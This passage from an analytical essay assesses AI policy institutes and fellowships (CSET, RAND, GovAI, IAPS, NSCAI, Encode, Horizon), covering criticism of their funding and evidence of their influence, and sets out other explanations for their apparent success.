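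Founders Pledge's charity evaluation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, reports that everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. That category is broad, and people who spend a year in Washington usually want to stay in the field. TechCongress, which has placed technologists in Congress since before Horizon existed, uses a stricter measure. Its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) counts 130 fellows, roughly a quarter of whom stayed in Congress: 30 had become full-time congressional staff, and five more were about to. The two percentages measure different outcomes, so they can't be used to rank the programs.

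### The criticism of Horizon

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington through Horizon. Horizon fellows worked for the three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, and for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to license AI companies. Others worked at the Defense Department, RAND and CSET.

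The AI researcher Deborah Raji and the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian feared that the fellows' backers would draw Congress toward speculative disasters and away from bias, misinformation and other present harms, and that licensing would protect the largest companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objected to the arrangement itself, because he thought fellows should not draft laws on subjects where their funder has policy interests. Open Philanthropy had ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

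Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said it did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the foundation had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon became independent. He also argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden the large companies most.

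The documents only partly support this. Politico found a 2022 description saying that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Under the original rules, Open Philanthropy, the funder, had to agree before a fellow could stay for a second term. A program that doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs can still attract mostly people who share its funder's concerns.

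The critics overreached on secrecy. Open Philanthropy had published a biography and host for each of the first 15 fellows, yet Fortune (2023) summarized the story by saying that it was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made a better point, which was that disclosure should make clear where fellows come from. A legislator talking to a colleague's aide is unlikely to check a foundation's website first. Zwetsloot also did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

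Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides. If so, those aides limited both what a donor could achieve through the fellow and how much credit the fellow could take for the senator's decisions.

The Washington Examiner later raised similar concerns about export controls. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it, so timing is the only evidence of a link. The newspaper also found that Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, which makes it hard to describe the program as serving only one party.

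### Did other think tanks copy CSET?

Helen Toner told ChinaTalk in 2025 that one of CSET's founding goals was to show think tanks a different way to operate, and that it had succeeded. She pointed to RAND's large program on technology and national security, and to CSIS's greater use of translations and data visualizations.

Toner runs CSET, so she has an interest in this account. Her CSIS examples are also about research methods, and a think tank can publish more translations without changing how many junior researchers it employs or who directs them. RAND's program resembled CSET's in staffing, but CSET's founder was running RAND by then and had the same donor's support. RAND is therefore weaker evidence of the approach's appeal than a rival adopting it unprompted would be.

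### Six records on five yardsticks

An entry in the next table counts as documented if a law, official record, grant page, staff list or outside source supports it, and as self-reported if the organization is its only source.

| | Policy influence | Quality and use of research | Later careers | Leader's departure | Independence from one funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Documented: staff who worked on chips joined the administration that restricted them. Unknown: effect of the papers | Self-reported: an agency used an explainer | Documented: White House, Commerce Department | Documented: survived two changes | Documented: low |
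| RAND's AI work | Documented: gave proposals for Biden's 2023 order. Unknown: how much officials kept | Self-reported: governments use it | Self-reported: employers named, no numbers | Documented: AI center changed director. Unknown: effect of losing Matheny | Documented: high for RAND as a whole. Unknown: AI center |
| GovAI | Documented: a vice-chair for the EU code of practice. Unknown: effect on the text | Self-reported: officials shared a survey | Self-reported: about 60 percent of fellows in the field after a year | Documented: survived its founder's exit | Self-reported: low |
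| IAPS | Self-reported: research used in two bills | Unknown | Self-reported: six of 12 fellows took AI-related jobs | Documented: survived a co-founder's exit | Unknown |
| NSCAI | Documented: proposals in the 2020 defense bill. Self-reported: 19 of them | Documented: Congress used it. Unknown: accuracy | Documented: 13 joined its successor | Not applicable: temporary body | Documented: a public body, but members had business interests |
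| Encode | Documented: co-sponsored SB 53. Self-reported: effect on the text | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The senior commission and the student-founded campaign have stronger records on policy influence than the mixed institutes. The commission can point to provisions in a law, and the campaign co-sponsored a law. There is good evidence that RAND contributed to the executive order, but mainly through its senior staff. The mixed institutes seem to do better on later careers, though unlike the commission, they set out to train people.

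The evidence on research quality is the weakest. Nobody outside the six organizations is known to have checked a sample of their reports for accuracy, or asked officials which ones arrived in time to be useful. 80,000 Hours reports that several experts warned that a lot of AI governance research may prove useless. Its examples of CSET's success are testimony, press citations and Matheny's appointment as a presidential adviser. But Matheny had run a government research agency before he founded CSET, so he might have been offered the job anyway.

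### Other explanations for the same record

Open Philanthropy gave large grants to all four institutes, and this money could explain both their mixed staff and their achievements. An institute with that kind of support can hire former officials and graduates at once, publish a great deal and send staff to every relevant hearing. A team of mid-career researchers could have done equally well with the same money. CSET has a longer record than IAPS, but it also received more than 25 times as much from Open Philanthropy.

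Other donors have paid for similar arrangements. The Wadhwani Foundation's *CSIS Launches Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies* describes a center whose founding director came from the Defense Department and would recruit technology experts. This suggests that the mix does not depend on Open Philanthropy's preferences. Nobody has compared the center's results with CSET's, so the example doesn't show whether the mix works.

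**Shared personal networks.** The six cases are not fully separate, because several people have held roles at more than one organization. Matheny founded CSET, runs RAND, served on the commission and once sat on Horizon's advisory board. Toner runs CSET and sits on GovAI's board. Lennart Heim went from GovAI to RAND, and his former colleague Markus Anderljung is also an adjunct fellow at CNAS. GovAI's affiliates include O'Keefe of LawAI, Jess Whittlestone of CLTR, and Michael Aird, who once helped lead the team that became IAPS and now runs an AI grant program at Longview Philanthropy. Mercer of CLTR co-wrote a report with ten people, including Whittlestone, Anderljung and GovAI co-founder Jade Leung.

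People who know each other recommend each other for jobs, invite each other to meetings and cite each other's papers. If Matheny's contacts explained why CSET, RAND and the commission all look influential, an observer might still credit the staffing they had in common. Leaving out the organizations he led or served on removes half the cases, including most of the well-documented influence on the federal government.

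Starting early may explain why governments turned to these organizations, whatever their mix of staff. Toner recalls that when CSET's founders said they wanted a whole organization for technology and national security, people asked whether they meant four people. GovAI had started even earlier. When governments wanted advice in 2023, officials would have called the few people who had already studied the subject, whether they worked under a former intelligence official or a philosophy graduate. GovAI fits this explanation well because it had little senior help from government at the time.

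IAPS fits it less well. It became an institute in 2023, when the field was getting crowded, and says two bills used its research in 2025. If the bills' sponsors confirmed that, it would be some evidence that a newcomer with experienced staff can still gain influence. But its research on chips began before the field got crowded.

New presidents fill many posts with people from think tanks who share their outlook. In January 2021 CNAS (2021) congratulated nine of its experts and alumni, along with two board members, on joining the Biden administration. Biden also nominated Victoria Nuland, a former chief executive of CNAS, for the third-ranking job at the State Department. CNAS was an established defense think tank, and most of the nine were senior specialists in defense, diplomacy or economics. It got its people into government without any new way of employing young engineers.

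CSET's staff joined the same administration in the same months. Officials who already favored limits on Chinese technology could have hired them for sharing that view, then adopted a policy the officials would have wanted anyway. The change of president in 2025 provides a rough test. President Trump revoked the AI order and dropped the last of Biden's chip rules, as one would expect if influence had depended partly on who was in office. IAPS says that Trump's AI Action Plan reflected its advice, which would be evidence against this, but only IAPS makes that claim.

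Survivorship bias can make mixing senior and junior staff look like a cause of success, because institutes that failed early have no staff page or annual report to study. Suppose donors start 40 institutes, 30 of them mixed because think tanks usually hire that way, and one in five of each kind succeeds. Six mixed institutes and two others will succeed. Someone who studies only those eight will find that three quarters are mixed, even though mixing made no difference.

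Success can also lead an organization to mix senior and junior staff. GovAI and IAPS began with young researchers, attracted money and attention, and then looked for people with government experience. Encode hired most of its experienced staff after SB 53 passed. A growing organization needs managers, lawyers and people who can talk to officials, and its first junior staff get older. In such cases, a staff list from 2026 will show a mix that did not exist when the organization did the work that made it known.

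The fellowship programs could provide a fairer test. Open Philanthropy noted that TechCongress received seven placement offers for each fellow in 2020, and that a similar program run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science had 100 congressional offices interested in 30 fellows in 2019, so at least 70 offices went without one. A researcher could compare the bills, hearings and later hiring of offices that got a fellow with those of offices that wanted one but didn't get one, though no known study has done so. Fellows choose among the offers and may prefer the most effective offices, which would skew the results. The comparison would also test technical staff in Congress rather than junior researchers at an institute.
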